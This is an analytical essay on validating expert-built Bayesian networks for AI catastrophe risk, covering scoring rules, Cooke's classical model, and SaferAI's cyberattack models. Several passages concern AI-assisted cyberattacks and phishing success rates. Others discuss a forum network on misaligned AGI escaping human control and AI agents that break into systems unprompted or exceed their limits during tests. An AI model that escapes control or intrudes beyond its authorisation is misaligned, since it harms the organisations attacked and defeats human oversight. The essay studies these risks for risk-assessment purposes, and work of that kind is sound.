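The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most for rare events. If a catastrophe happened, a forecast of 0.37% would get a Brier score of 0.993 and a forecast of 0.037% would get 0.999, although the first had given the event ten times the probability. Their logarithmic scores would be 5.6 and 7.9. The logarithmic rule therefore suits small probabilities better, though it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. Until a catastrophe happens, a forecast of zero gets a perfect score every year under either rule, so scoring the outcome node on a short record would reward forecasts that are too low.

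### How uncertain a score is

A score from a few cases needs a confidence interval. *How Reliable Is a Measure of Model Reliability?* (Kozniewski, Cypko and Druzdzel, 2016) shows how to calculate one for a network that clinicians in Leipzig built to stage cancers of the larynx. The network has 303 nodes and 78,606 probabilities, all from experts, but only 66 patient records were ready for testing.

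The researchers used the bootstrap. A computer draws 66 records at random from the original 66, so some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the measure of accuracy. It repeats this many times, and the middle 90% of the results form a 90% confidence interval. For one tumour stage, the network seemed too cautious, because its probabilities were less extreme than the observed frequencies. For another, it seemed better calibrated, but the interval was so wide that the researchers wanted more patients before judging. When they tried the method on a large set of forest cover records, the intervals narrowed little beyond roughly 2,000 cases.

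The bootstrap fails when the event is missing from the record. If a validator resamples ten years without the event, every sample also lacks it, and the interval for the yearly risk runs from zero to zero, even though ten such years are compatible with risks of up to 26%. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem. For the two failures in ten attacks, the exact 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 56%, which includes both networks' forecasts.

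### Counting failed defences

How many attacks would settle the matter? Each one multiplies the likelihood ratio between the two networks. A failure multiplies it by 0.189 / 0.10 = 1.89, in favour of the network with C. A success multiplies it by 0.811 / 0.90 = 0.901, in favour of the rival. If the network with C is right, failures make up 18.9% of cases, so the average change in the logarithm of the ratio is:

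0.189 × ln 1.89 + 0.811 × ln 0.901 = 0.120 − 0.084 = 0.0358 per attack

To reach a ratio of 10, the expected number of attacks is:

n = ln 10 / 0.0358 = 2.303 / 0.0358 ≈ 64

Counting years without a catastrophe takes far longer. The networks put the yearly risk at 0.369% and 0.212%, so the argument from quiet years gives:

n = ln 10 / ln(0.99788 / 0.99631) ≈ 1,460 years

Quiet years also favour the lower forecast, whether or not it is right, because both networks predict that nearly all years will be quiet. A record of attacks tends to favour whichever network is closer to the truth.

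The figure of 64 is an average, so 64 attacks may not be enough to reach a ratio of 10 to 1. Twelve failures in 64 attacks would give a ratio of about 9 to 1, and thirteen would give 19 to 1. Even if the network with C is right, there is only a 43% chance of thirteen or more failures, and there is a 12% chance of so few that the record favours the rival. With twice as many attacks, the chance of reaching 10 to 1 rises to roughly 70%.

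In the invented network, a large attack has a 3.6% probability each year, so observing 64 of them would take almost 1,800 years, longer than the wait for quiet years. The method saves time only if the attacks come from a more plentiful source, such as smaller attacks on many organisations. These must resemble the attacks that could cause a catastrophe, with attackers of similar skill using similar AI against similar kinds of defences.

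The attackers must also have chosen when to attack. If officials instead stage exercises on random dates, both networks predict that the defences will fail 10% of the time. The networks differ only on whether real attacks coincide with weak defences, and random dates remove that link. A hundred such exercises would help to test the 10% figure, but could not show which network is right.

The calculation also assumes that each attack is drawn separately from times that differ in AI capability. If all 64 attacks happen in one year, C is the same for all of them. The network then implies that defences will fail in either about 30% or about 5% of the attacks, and 18.9% is the average of the two. A validator who can find out how capable AI was at the time of each attack should group the attacks by capability and score each group separately, which tests the two rows of the table for F directly.

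Finally, someone has to judge whether the defences failed, and that judgement can be wrong. Ordinary scoring rules treat the recorded outcome as certain. Renooij's *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth* proposes a score that allows for doubt about it. If investigators overlook half of all failures, a true rate of 18.9% appears as 9.4%, and a long record will give strong evidence for the wrong network.

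### From failed defences to catastrophe

If the network with C passes this test easily, the validator has good evidence about attacks and defences, but none about the last table, which gives the probability of catastrophe after each combination of the two. If a successful attack causes a catastrophe with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5, the yearly risk is 0.06%; with probability 0.9, it is 0.64%. The network's predictions about defences are the same in both cases, so the validator could not distinguish them by scoring attacks only for failed defences, however many attacks there were.

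Engineers have a similar problem with large simulations. *Probabilistic Validation Theoretical Foundation* reviews two standards from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. One recommends validating each component of a model before the whole system. The other covers a simulation's accuracy only under the conditions of actual experiments. Someone validating a catastrophe network can test its lower levels, but has no experiment for testing the whole network.

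Hospital records of smaller attacks may show how often defences fail, and even how much harm follows at one hospital. But they provide little evidence about what would happen if hundreds of hospitals failed together and could not send their patients to one another.

### Precursors and near misses

A precursor is an event that completes part of a sequence leading to catastrophe, and a near miss is one that completes most of it. The validator first sets criteria for both, then collects every event from a fixed period that meets them, including unremarkable ones. For each event, the validator uses the network to calculate the probability that a catastrophe would follow.

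| What people know | Probability of catastrophe in the invented network |
|---|---|
| The defences would fail, but nobody knows whether an attack is coming | 3.4% |
| An attack has begun, and the state of the defences is unknown | 10.3% |
| An attack has begun, and the defences have held | 1% |
| An attack has begun, and the defences have failed | 50% |

The validator can turn a count of precursors into a rough estimate of the yearly risk. If a search of 50 years of records finds five large attacks, multiplying five by 10.3% and dividing by 50 years gives 1.0% a year, nearly three times the network's 0.37%. At the network's rate of attacks, five or more in 50 years would happen only about 3% of the time, so the validator should suspect that the table for A is wrong. Each attack should count only once, so the validator should not also add the 50% for an attack that got through.

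Near misses can also test the last table, which the count of failed defences does not test. This table gives a 0.5 probability of catastrophe once attackers break through. If they had broken through five times without causing a catastrophe, the probability of that run under the network would be 0.5⁵, or 3%. Unfortunately, the network implies that a large attack and failed defences coincide only once every 147 years.

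Near misses may be most valuable for a simpler check, in which the validator tries to enter each one into the network. The original version could not represent a serious AI accident with no attacker, so a single well-documented near miss of that kind would have exposed the missing node.

The main weakness of the yearly estimate is that its 10.3% comes from the network. Observed attacks replace only the network's rate of attacks, so the result still depends just as much on the untested 0.5. Reporting is also a problem because organisations hide embarrassing failures and publicise successful defences, and a new reporting law can double the number of known near misses without any change in the danger. People can also take an attack that failed at the last moment as evidence either that the defences are fragile or that the last layer works.

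### Past cases withheld from the builders

Kozniewski and colleagues consider testing on unseen cases arguably the strongest objective way to assess accuracy. For an expert-built network, this means collecting real cases that the builders did not use. Someone else should choose the cases by a rule, such as every attack reported in two particular years, and keep them from the builders until the network is finished. The validator then enters only what people knew before each outcome, records the forecast and then scores it.

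The test is quick because the outcomes already exist, and nobody has to judge whether a result looks plausible. The spinal researchers' patient cases were a partial example, though some were labelled using clinical judgment.

Test cases are harder to hide from experts than from algorithms. A security specialist will have read about any famous attack, and what they learned from it may have influenced the network's probability tables even if nobody mentioned it in the interviews. The validator can prefer obscure cases, and can ask the experts afterwards which ones they recognised and score those separately.

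How the cases were chosen matters as much. Failures get more publicity, so a collection of 20 well-known attacks might include 10 in which the defences failed. The invented network would predict about four, and the validator might wrongly conclude that it is far too optimistic, when the difference arises only because the collection contains an unusually high share of failures. The area under the curve is less affected because it compares failures with successes and does not depend on how many there are of each. Such a collection can therefore support the ranking claim but not the absolute claim.

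### Forecasts registered in advance

The builders can rule out hindsight completely by freezing one version of the network and publishing its forecasts for the coming years. Each forecast needs exact wording, a deadline, and a named person or source to settle the outcome. For the invented network, the builders might forecast how many organisations will report a successful attack, or whether an AI system will pass a specified test of dangerous capability. If they later revise the network, they must also keep scoring the old version, because otherwise they could drop each bad result at the next update.

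Many forecasts together can test calibration fairly soon. Suppose the network gives each of 50 independent events a probability of 10%. If those probabilities are right, about five events should happen, and the probability of ten or more is about 2.5%. But events that share a cause are not separate tests. If one unexpected advance in AI makes 20 of them happen, that is evidence of one large error in the network rather than 20 separate errors.

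Conditional forecasts are also hard to score when the condition is rare. A validator most needs to score forecasts such as "If a large attack happens, the defences will fail with probability 18.9%", but in most years no large attack happens and the forecast lapses. Builders may then fill the register with questions that are sure to have answers, such as how many papers on AI security will appear. A good record on those questions, like existing forecasting records on AI, helps validate the network only to the extent that the questions are relevant to it.

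### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

Besides testing the network, a validator can test the experts who supplied its numbers. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, does this with seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst already knows or will learn after the interviews. For the invented network, a seed question might ask what share of a country's hospitals reported a successful cyberattack last year.

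Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. For each question, the expert gives three figures, usually the 5%, 50% and 95% points. An expert who gives 20, 50 and 80 believes that the true value has a 5% chance of being below 20, a 45% chance of being between 20 and 50, and so on. These figures divide the possible values into four bins with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst finds the share s of true values that fell into each bin and calculates:

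T = 2 × (number of questions) × sum over the bins of s × ln(s / p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, which analysts calculate from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. For each question, analysts sum p × ln(p / r) over the bins, where r is the share of the range of possible values in each bin, and then average these sums over the questions. The expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

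The table shows a worked example of this with two invented experts and ten seed questions. To keep it short, each expert gives similar figures for every question, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Typical 5%, 50% and 95% points | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in each of the four bins | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| T | 2.1 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.0018 |
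| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Weight | 98% | 2% |

The confident expert's ranges were three times narrower, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when one would be expected. Calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores rarely do, so an expert can't gain much weight by pretending to be sure.

Cooke's followers prefer this to adding up Brier scores. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, repeat Cooke's example of a person who gives an unfamiliar coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss. The person's total score is the same after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. This is a fair objection to reading a total score by itself, but it is weaker when the validator compares forecasters, because anyone who had said 90% would score much better after 100 heads.

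### Whether the weights help

Experts need the check because fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015, according to Colson and Cooke in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. It is less clear how much weighting experts by performance improves the combined answer.

Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the analysts had tested the weights on the same seed questions they had used to calculate them, and judged success by the same formula. Analysts can rarely score the experts' answers to the questions of interest, so later studies calculated weights from some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest.

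Researchers also disagreed about how to divide the questions. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, removed one question at a time and found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and half the tosses so far have been heads, so both experts have the same weight. Removing one tail upsets this balance and makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second. The combined forecast of tails for the removed toss then falls from 50% to 32%.

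Colson and Cooke instead used every possible set of 80% of the questions for weighting and tested on the remaining 20%. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. In one study, from San Diego, performance weights did worse however many questions the analysts used for weighting. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, including those 33, and found that performance weights did better in 42.

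These wins come from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. In the larger set, the average calibration score on unseen questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. The test also somewhat favors narrow ranges, because they always raise the information score, while a study with ten seed questions leaves only two for each test, too few to reveal much overconfidence. Equal weights may therefore be safer for a network that has to support an absolute claim, unless one expert is clearly much better than the rest.

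There is good evidence that such experts exist. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. If experts differed only by luck, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. They did not, and the researchers rejected luck as the explanation at significance levels of one in a million or less.

Experts also have to answer many seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites one estimate that the Classical Method needs more than 10, and another that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Calleo adds that questions provide less information when their answers share a common cause. If all the questions concern cyberattacks in one unusually bad year, a well-calibrated expert can miss most of them because of a single surprise. In his simulations,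 the standard score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 questions provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number provides no more information than about 15 independent ones. His corrections depend on how the analyst models the common cause, so they do not determine which individual experts to trust.

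Where language models supply the estimates, as in some of SaferAI's work, seed questions take almost no effort to add. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of models answering MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice academic questions. With five seed questions per subject, the weighted panel answered 85.9% correctly, compared with 86.5% for a rival weighting method. With fifty, the panel reached 87.4% and the rival 86.8%. These questions have settled answers, though, and skill at them may have little to do with estimating the probability of an attack.

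The same doubt applies to experts. Seed questions have answers because the events they ask about happen, while the most important entries in a catastrophe network concern events that have not happened. Someone who judges hospital breaches well may have no special insight into the 0.5. The 5% and 95% points also don't test whether an expert can tell one chance in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

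### Judging how variables go together

Ordinary seed questions each cover one quantity, but the rival network's worst error is about the relation between attacks and weak defences. *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks* (Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts can judge relations between quantities. Seven specialists in water and flood risk each drew a network of ten tributaries of the river Meuse, which took them less than half an hour. The arrows in this type of network carry correlations instead of leading to conditional probability tables.

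The researchers compared the implied correlations for nine of the tributaries with those in records of 106 periods of high water. They calculated each expert's score as 1 minus a measure of the distance between the two sets of correlations, so a perfect answer gets 1. The seven experts scored between 0.17 and 0.44, all above 0.15, the level that only 5% of randomly generated networks exceeded. On separate questions about the size of extreme flows in single tributaries, only two of the seven passed the usual test of calibration. One of the experts who did worst on those questions had the second-best score on correlations.

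This is encouraging for expert-built networks, but one of the two tests is easier than the other, as Rongen and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who knows that the same rain falls on neighbouring valleys should do better than a random network. The score also penalises some errors more than others of the same size. If the true correlation between two rivers is 0.6, an expert who says 0.3 scores 0.85, while one who says 0.9 scores only 0.67. That may be why the expert who gave the highest correlations came last.

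Weighting the experts by performance made almost no difference here. The average of all seven experts scored 0.439 with equal weights and 0.437 with performance weights, close to the best individual's 0.444. When the researchers added an imaginary bad expert, performance weights did better than equal weights.

A validator of the invented network could write seed questions of this kind, such as what share of hospitals that suffered an attack had failed a security test beforehand, compared with hospitals in general. An expert who expects no difference would probably also have left out C.

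### Uncertainty as a measure of validity

Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2024) propose a way to validate a final forecast without outcome data for it. They presented the method in *Probabilistic Validation Methodology for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* at PSAM 17, a conference on safety assessment. They developed it for simulations of nuclear plants, where data often exist for components but not for the whole system. They measure a prediction's validity by its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and then check whether the total uncertainty is acceptable for the decision.

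The analysts first list every source of uncertainty, from the inputs to the form of the model, and screen out those that hardly affect the result. They describe uncertainty due to lack of knowledge separately from uncertainty due to chance, and carry both through the model to the final prediction. They use whatever data exist at lower levels to narrow the range of predicted values, then compare that range with a limit chosen beforehand. If the prediction fails this test, they rank the sources of uncertainty to see where new data would help most.

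The invented network's yearly risk ranged from 0.046% to 1.4% because the probability of C and the probability of catastrophe after a successful attack were both uncertain. The network would be acceptable for checking a limit of 2%, which is above the whole range, but not a limit of 0.5%, which falls inside it. Fixing the probability of C at 0.20 would narrow the range to between 0.10% and 0.64%, while fixing the probability of catastrophe at 0.5 would narrow it to between 0.14% and 0.82%. Research on C would therefore help slightly more, but fixing either probability alone would not be enough for the 0.5% limit.

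This is a sensible way to decide whether a forecast is precise enough to use. But when it is used to measure validity, people who overlook a source of uncertainty get a better result, because their range is narrower. Builders who never thought of accidents, for example, would look more trustworthy than those who did. Bui and colleagues accept a prediction only if the analysis has properly covered all the important sources of uncertainty, but nobody can confirm that for an unprecedented event.

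The hardest source of uncertainty to quantify is the form of the model, which may, for example, be missing an arrow or node. Bui and colleagues include a step for estimating this uncertainty when no data exist, but leave developing that step to future work. Their main demonstration used a fire simulation in a hypothetical risk assessment for a nuclear plant, so it could not show whether predictions that pass turn out to be accurate.

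The method is more convincing when it rejects a network than when it passes one. Adding a forgotten source of uncertainty normally widens the range, so a network already too uncertain to support a decision will usually remain so. A network that passes could still fail if someone identifies another route to catastrophe.

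## How far existing AI risk networks have been tested

Three projects show which of these tests the builders of AI risk networks have used. SaferAI has modelled AI-assisted cyberattacks, a research centre at UC Berkeley has sketched a network that models phishing, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum presents one that models existential catastrophe. SaferAI has tested its models the most, but mainly by comparing different people's judgments.

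### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI modelled nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen login details, floods of traffic that knock a service offline, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. Each model calculates the yearly damage as a product:

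expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of success at each step of the attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. The network's input is the hardest task an AI system can solve on either Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The rest of the network describes how each factor changes as AI solves harder tasks.

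This design leaves out some links between steps. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their networks cannot calculate, for example, how likely one step is to succeed given that another did. A validator therefore cannot mark some steps of an attack as successful and check whether the other probabilities change sensibly.

The researchers revised their list of scenarios several times with four cybersecurity experts. They then estimated the risk without AI from statistics and past cases, and had each of the nine baselines reviewed by one expert. The researchers usually accepted the reviewer's corrections, but they warn that seeing a finished model may have anchored the reviewers. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them, which would cost more. Unlike using one reviewer per model, this would also show how much the experts disagree.

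To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small companies. It had ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert had up to 50 values to estimate, with a range and a reason for each. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human expert screened its estimates for implausible values.

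### What SaferAI's comparisons found

Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts were suitably uncertain, reasoning that people who disagree with their colleagues should be less sure of themselves. For each expert, they measured the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. The correlations varied widely between experts, from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

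This test measures the experts' modesty rather than their accuracy. All nine could score well while sharing the same mistake, and an expert who was rightly confident when the others were wrong would lose marks. Murray and colleagues accept that the whole group may be far from the truth. Seed questions, which have known answers, would have been a better check on calibration.

The researchers also compared the language model with the experts on the ransomware scenario. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Errors in quantities matter a great deal because the risk model multiplies the quantities together. If the language model halved the experts' figures for attackers, attempts and damage, the total would be an eighth as large. In some comparisons,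 the experts' estimate of how much AI increases total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

Murray and colleagues suspect that the language model's totals are too low, but the experts' may be too high. The comparison also covers only one scenario, and the researchers relied on the language model for the other eight.

Two of those eight, covering state espionage and ransomware against large companies, gave the suspicious result that expected damage *fell* when attackers gained access to the best AI of October 2025. The language model explained that current AI would mislead and hinder skilled attackers. However, it acknowledged that the most capable attackers could limit this problem, and an attacker can also stop using an unhelpful tool.

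Murray and colleagues found a second cause. The language model often gave much narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean depends on its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack without AI would most likely cause $2 million in damage, but could cause anywhere from $1 million to $20 million. The mean is (1 + 8 + 20) / 6, or $4.8 million. If the language model's estimate for an attack with AI is most likely $2.2 million, with a range of $1.5 million to $3.5 million, the mean is $2.3 million. The expected damage falls by about half even though the most likely damage rises.

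A directional test would flag this for correction. The researchers consider their results useful for setting priorities and judging the direction of change. These two scenarios are a reason to doubt that the results can be used to judge direction, because a narrow range can reverse it.

### An illustrative phishing network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, proposes using Bayesian networks to measure how close AI is to a risk threshold, the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. Its example is a small network in which factors such as AI's command of language and a company's email filters determine whether an employee opens a malicious email.

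The researchers present the network as an illustration and report no tests of it. For future work, they propose testing five of Pitchforth and Mengersen's seven kinds of validity, leaving out convergent and discriminant validity. To test predictive validity, they suggest giving the network data from before a new incident and checking whether it predicts the incident. One incident cannot show whether the network's probabilities are accurate, since an estimate of 10% may have been correct even if the incident happened.

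This network would be unusually easy to score because employees open malicious emails every day. But accurate forecasts of opened emails would not show where society should set the threshold or how much harm follows. The researchers also warn that the industry reports used to estimate such networks may exaggerate threats to sell security products.

### A network of catastrophe from misaligned AI

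The forum post, *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) with goals that conflict with what people want. Its author specialises in modelling complex reasoning and says they are not an expert in AI. Some of the probabilities come from earlier analyses, and others are the author's placeholders for experts to improve.

The network has five inputs:

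- whether a working AGI design exists
- whether AGI is affordable
- whether the systems people put it into give it the means to cause a catastrophe
- whether the people deploying it misunderstand those systems
- whether its dangerous features are hidden from them

In the network, catastrophe occurs only if people build an AGI, its goals are misaligned, it can escape human control and it has enough power. The estimated probability of catastrophe by 2070 is 1.68%, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points.

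The post includes every probability table, so anyone can check the result. With the central values for 2070:

P(catastrophe) = 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.472 × 0.395 = 0.0158

The first three numbers are the probabilities of a working design, affordability and vulnerable systems. The fourth is the probability that an AGI with this design would be both misaligned and able to escape control. The last combines the probabilities that people want such an AGI, that someone builds it and that it then causes the catastrophe. The result, 1.58%, is close to the published 1.68%. A small difference is unsurprising because the author's simulation draws the numbers from ranges.

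Setting each input to its limits in turn shows which ones matter most:

| Input | Catastrophe by 2070 if false | Catastrophe by 2070 if true |
|---|---|---|
| The systems give AGI the means | 0 | 7.9% |
| A working design exists | 0 | 2.4% |
| AGI is affordable | 0 | 2.4% |
| Dangerous features are hidden | 0.23% | 2.9% |
| Deployers misunderstand the systems | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The zeros follow from the network's definitions, so they provide little evidence. A more revealing test assumes that AGI is feasible and that everyone can see it would be misaligned, uncontrollable and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The network then gives only a 1% chance that people would want it, but a 50% chance that someone would build it anyway. The author defends the 50% figure by citing rivalry between developers and curiosity, and calls it a strong candidate for research. A reviewer might accept the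 figure, but should at least see it. When the dangers are visible, about 85% of the remaining risk comes from AGI that people build without wanting to deploy it.

Another weakness is that the network treats a working AGI design and affordability as independent. News that AGI had become affordable would probably make most people more confident that a working design existed, since the same research could lead to both. If the two always occurred together, the risk would be 2.4%, about 50% higher than if they were independent.

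One node also has a confusing label. The author introduces it as the probability of recognising an AGI's harmful features, but in the tables "true" means those features are hidden. A modeller who swapped the two states would get the same forecast for 2070, because the input for that year is 50%. The mistake would show in the extreme values, which differ by a factor of more than 12.

The author notes that another analysis reached a very similar estimate, but this agreement may be only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. The network relies heavily on a 2021 analysis by Joseph Carlsmith, and the author also praises someone else's study of the uncertainty in Carlsmith's argument. If that study is the other analysis, both estimates have the same main source.

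### The tests so far

| Network | Test | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyber models | Review of the scenarios | Four cybersecurity experts | A revised list of nine |
| | Review of each baseline | One expert per model | Corrections, which the builders usually accepted |
| | Comparison of experts' ranges with their distance from the group | SaferAI, with nine experts | Correlations from 0.08 to 0.8 |
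| | Comparison of a language model with experts | SaferAI, on one scenario | Similar probabilities; quantities up to 70% lower |
| | Screening of the language model's estimates | One expert | A check for implausible values, not for accuracy |
| Berkeley's phishing network | None reported | – | Five kinds of test proposed |
| Forum network | Simulation with uncertain inputs | The author | 1.68%, with a standard deviation of 1.25 points |
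| | Comparison with another estimate | The author | Very similar |

None of these tests compares a forecast with an outcome. In SaferAI's companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues describe the method as "validated through extensive application" to cyberattacks. Applying the method shows that people can carry it out, but not that its forecasts are right. SaferAI also designed the method to cover loss of control over AI, but has tested it most extensively on cyberattacks.

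### Trials and cyber ranges

Some parts of these networks could be scored with data that already exist or that researchers could collect, such as results from uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. In a phishing study by Heiding and colleagues, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes, 54% of targets clicked on a link in messages from an automated AI system. Messages by human experts did about as well, while 12% of targets clicked on a link in ordinary phishing messages. These results are relevant to the phishing network's email-quality nodes and to the first step of several SaferAI models.

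The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial needs only about 16 people per group to detect a difference as large as 12% versus 54%. If AI raised the success rate of some other step from 30% to 45%, a trial would need about 160 per group to detect it. Skilled hackers are also much harder to recruit than people who read email.

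A click in a trial is also not equivalent to a successful attack, because a real email may first have to pass a filter. In the same phishing study, a language model caught 97.25% of the malicious emails without any false alarms. If every company had such a filter, about 1.5% of the AI system's emails (54% × 2.75%) would lead to a click. This assumes that the emails the filter misses are no more persuasive than the rest. A well-written email may both pass the filter and persuade the reader, so a network with no link between passing the filter and getting a click could underestimate the risk.

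Cyber ranges are practice networks that people or AI agents can attack without doing harm. They could test the probabilities of individual steps, but later steps are harder to test because fewer attempts reach them. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, only about 13 of 100 attempts will reach the fifth. Testers can start some attempts partway through, but the attackers then lack what they would have learned in the earlier steps. A range may also have no defenders watching it, or contain weaknesses that its designers planted for attackers to find. Murray and colleagues add that nobody can run a realistic trial of a top state attacking an espionage target, and that trials cannot measure AI systems that do not yet exist.

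Neither kind of test measures how many attackers there are, how often they try or how much damage they do. In SaferAI's analysis, these three factors and the probability of success contribute similarly to the total uncertainty, so even perfect data on the probability of success would leave most of it.

### Incidents and crime statistics

Real incidents can provide evidence about those other factors. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month, which is relevant to the number of attempts per attacker. That factor was never the main reason for a change in risk in SaferAI's models, partly because the language model's estimates were based on attackers being short of infrastructure and afraid of detection.

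In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. This is hard to reconcile with the SaferAI model in which AI makes state espionage less damaging, because skilled attackers would be unlikely to rely on AI so much if it mostly hindered them. The report does not refute the model, however, since the group might have succeeded more often without AI.

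Both incidents became public because they were remarkable, so they cannot show how often such attacks happen or fail.

Intrusions that AI agents carry out without anyone's authorisation bear on different nodes. SaferAI's models start with human attackers, so they don't cover an agent that breaks into a company's systems on its own initiative. In the forum network, such cases bear on the probabilities that AI has misaligned goals and escapes control, both of which are 60% or 80% once a working design exists. However, developers often test hacking ability by telling an agent to attack something, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. An agent that exceeds its limits in such a test is weak evidence of how an agent doing office work would behave. To estimate a rate, the validator would also need to count the agents that stayed within their limits.

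Crime statistics are another possible test. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears in the yearly figures, people can review the model. But SaferAI's forecasts assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI without safeguards. If only a share q of attackers do so, and AI multiplies their damage by u, the total rises by a factor of:

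1 + q × (u − 1)

If AI increased the damage each attacker does tenfold but only 10% of attackers used it, total damage would rise by a factor of only 1.9. A small rise could therefore mean either that the model is wrong or that few attackers have adopted AI, so testing the model requires measuring adoption separately. A large rise can be just as ambiguous. The number of phishing attacks recorded by an industry group quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but much of that period came before capable AI was widely available.

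### Experts' record on AI

The networks also depend on how well experts anticipate AI progress, which can be partly checked using phishing. In 2022, Lohn and Jackson modelled the effect of AI on cyberattacks. They expected human experts' phishing messages to get clicks 30% of the time, and AI matched that rate only under optimistic assumptions about its capabilities. By 2024, Heiding and colleagues had found that AI and human experts both got clicks 54% of the time. This suggests that the less optimistic assumptions were too cautious, but one forecast on one task is not enough to establish whether experts generally underestimate AI.

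Such errors would affect the networks differently. The forum network's inputs are tied to dates, so if AI develops faster than its sources expected, the forecast for 2070 will be too low. SaferAI's experts instead estimated what would follow if AI could solve a given task. Those estimates don't depend on when AI gains that ability, but they would be wrong if the experts misjudged how it would affect real attacks.

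A validator should therefore score the two skills separately. Experts could forecast next year's benchmark results to test their sense of timing. They could also predict the results of uplift trials before seeing them, given a description of what the AI can do. The second exercise is closer to the judgment SaferAI's models depend on, and researchers could give it to the nine experts and the language model together.

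### When validation expires

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend updating risk models with new evaluations, incidents and exercises in which testers attack a system. They also say researchers still need to develop reliable links between laboratory tests and real-world risk. But adding new data to a model does not make the earlier validation current, because those tests may have covered conditions that no longer exist.

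AI capabilities change quickly. In May 2024, the language model GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and by October 2025, when SaferAI ran its simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55%. SaferAI's model partly allows for this by letting users enter a new benchmark result without interviewing the experts again. But once AI can solve its hardest task, the input is in its highest state, and further progress does not change the forecast.

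Attackers also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. A model that requires successful encryption would underestimate the probability that such attacks succeed. If encryption succeeds 80% of the time, removing that step raises the probability by a quarter. SaferAI's models also leave out how defenders might respond to AI, so a widely adopted new defence could make their estimates too high.

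The builders could agree in advance on what would trigger new tests. A reasonable list might be:

| Trigger | What may be out of date | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves the hardest task in the model | The states of the input node | Choose harder tasks and ask experts about the new states |
| Attackers no longer need one of the steps | The diagram and the formula for success | Review the structure |
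| A new defence or safeguard becomes common | The probabilities of the steps it affects | Run new exercises and estimate those steps again |
| Someone cannot enter a real incident into the network | The list of nodes and states | Review the content with new experts |
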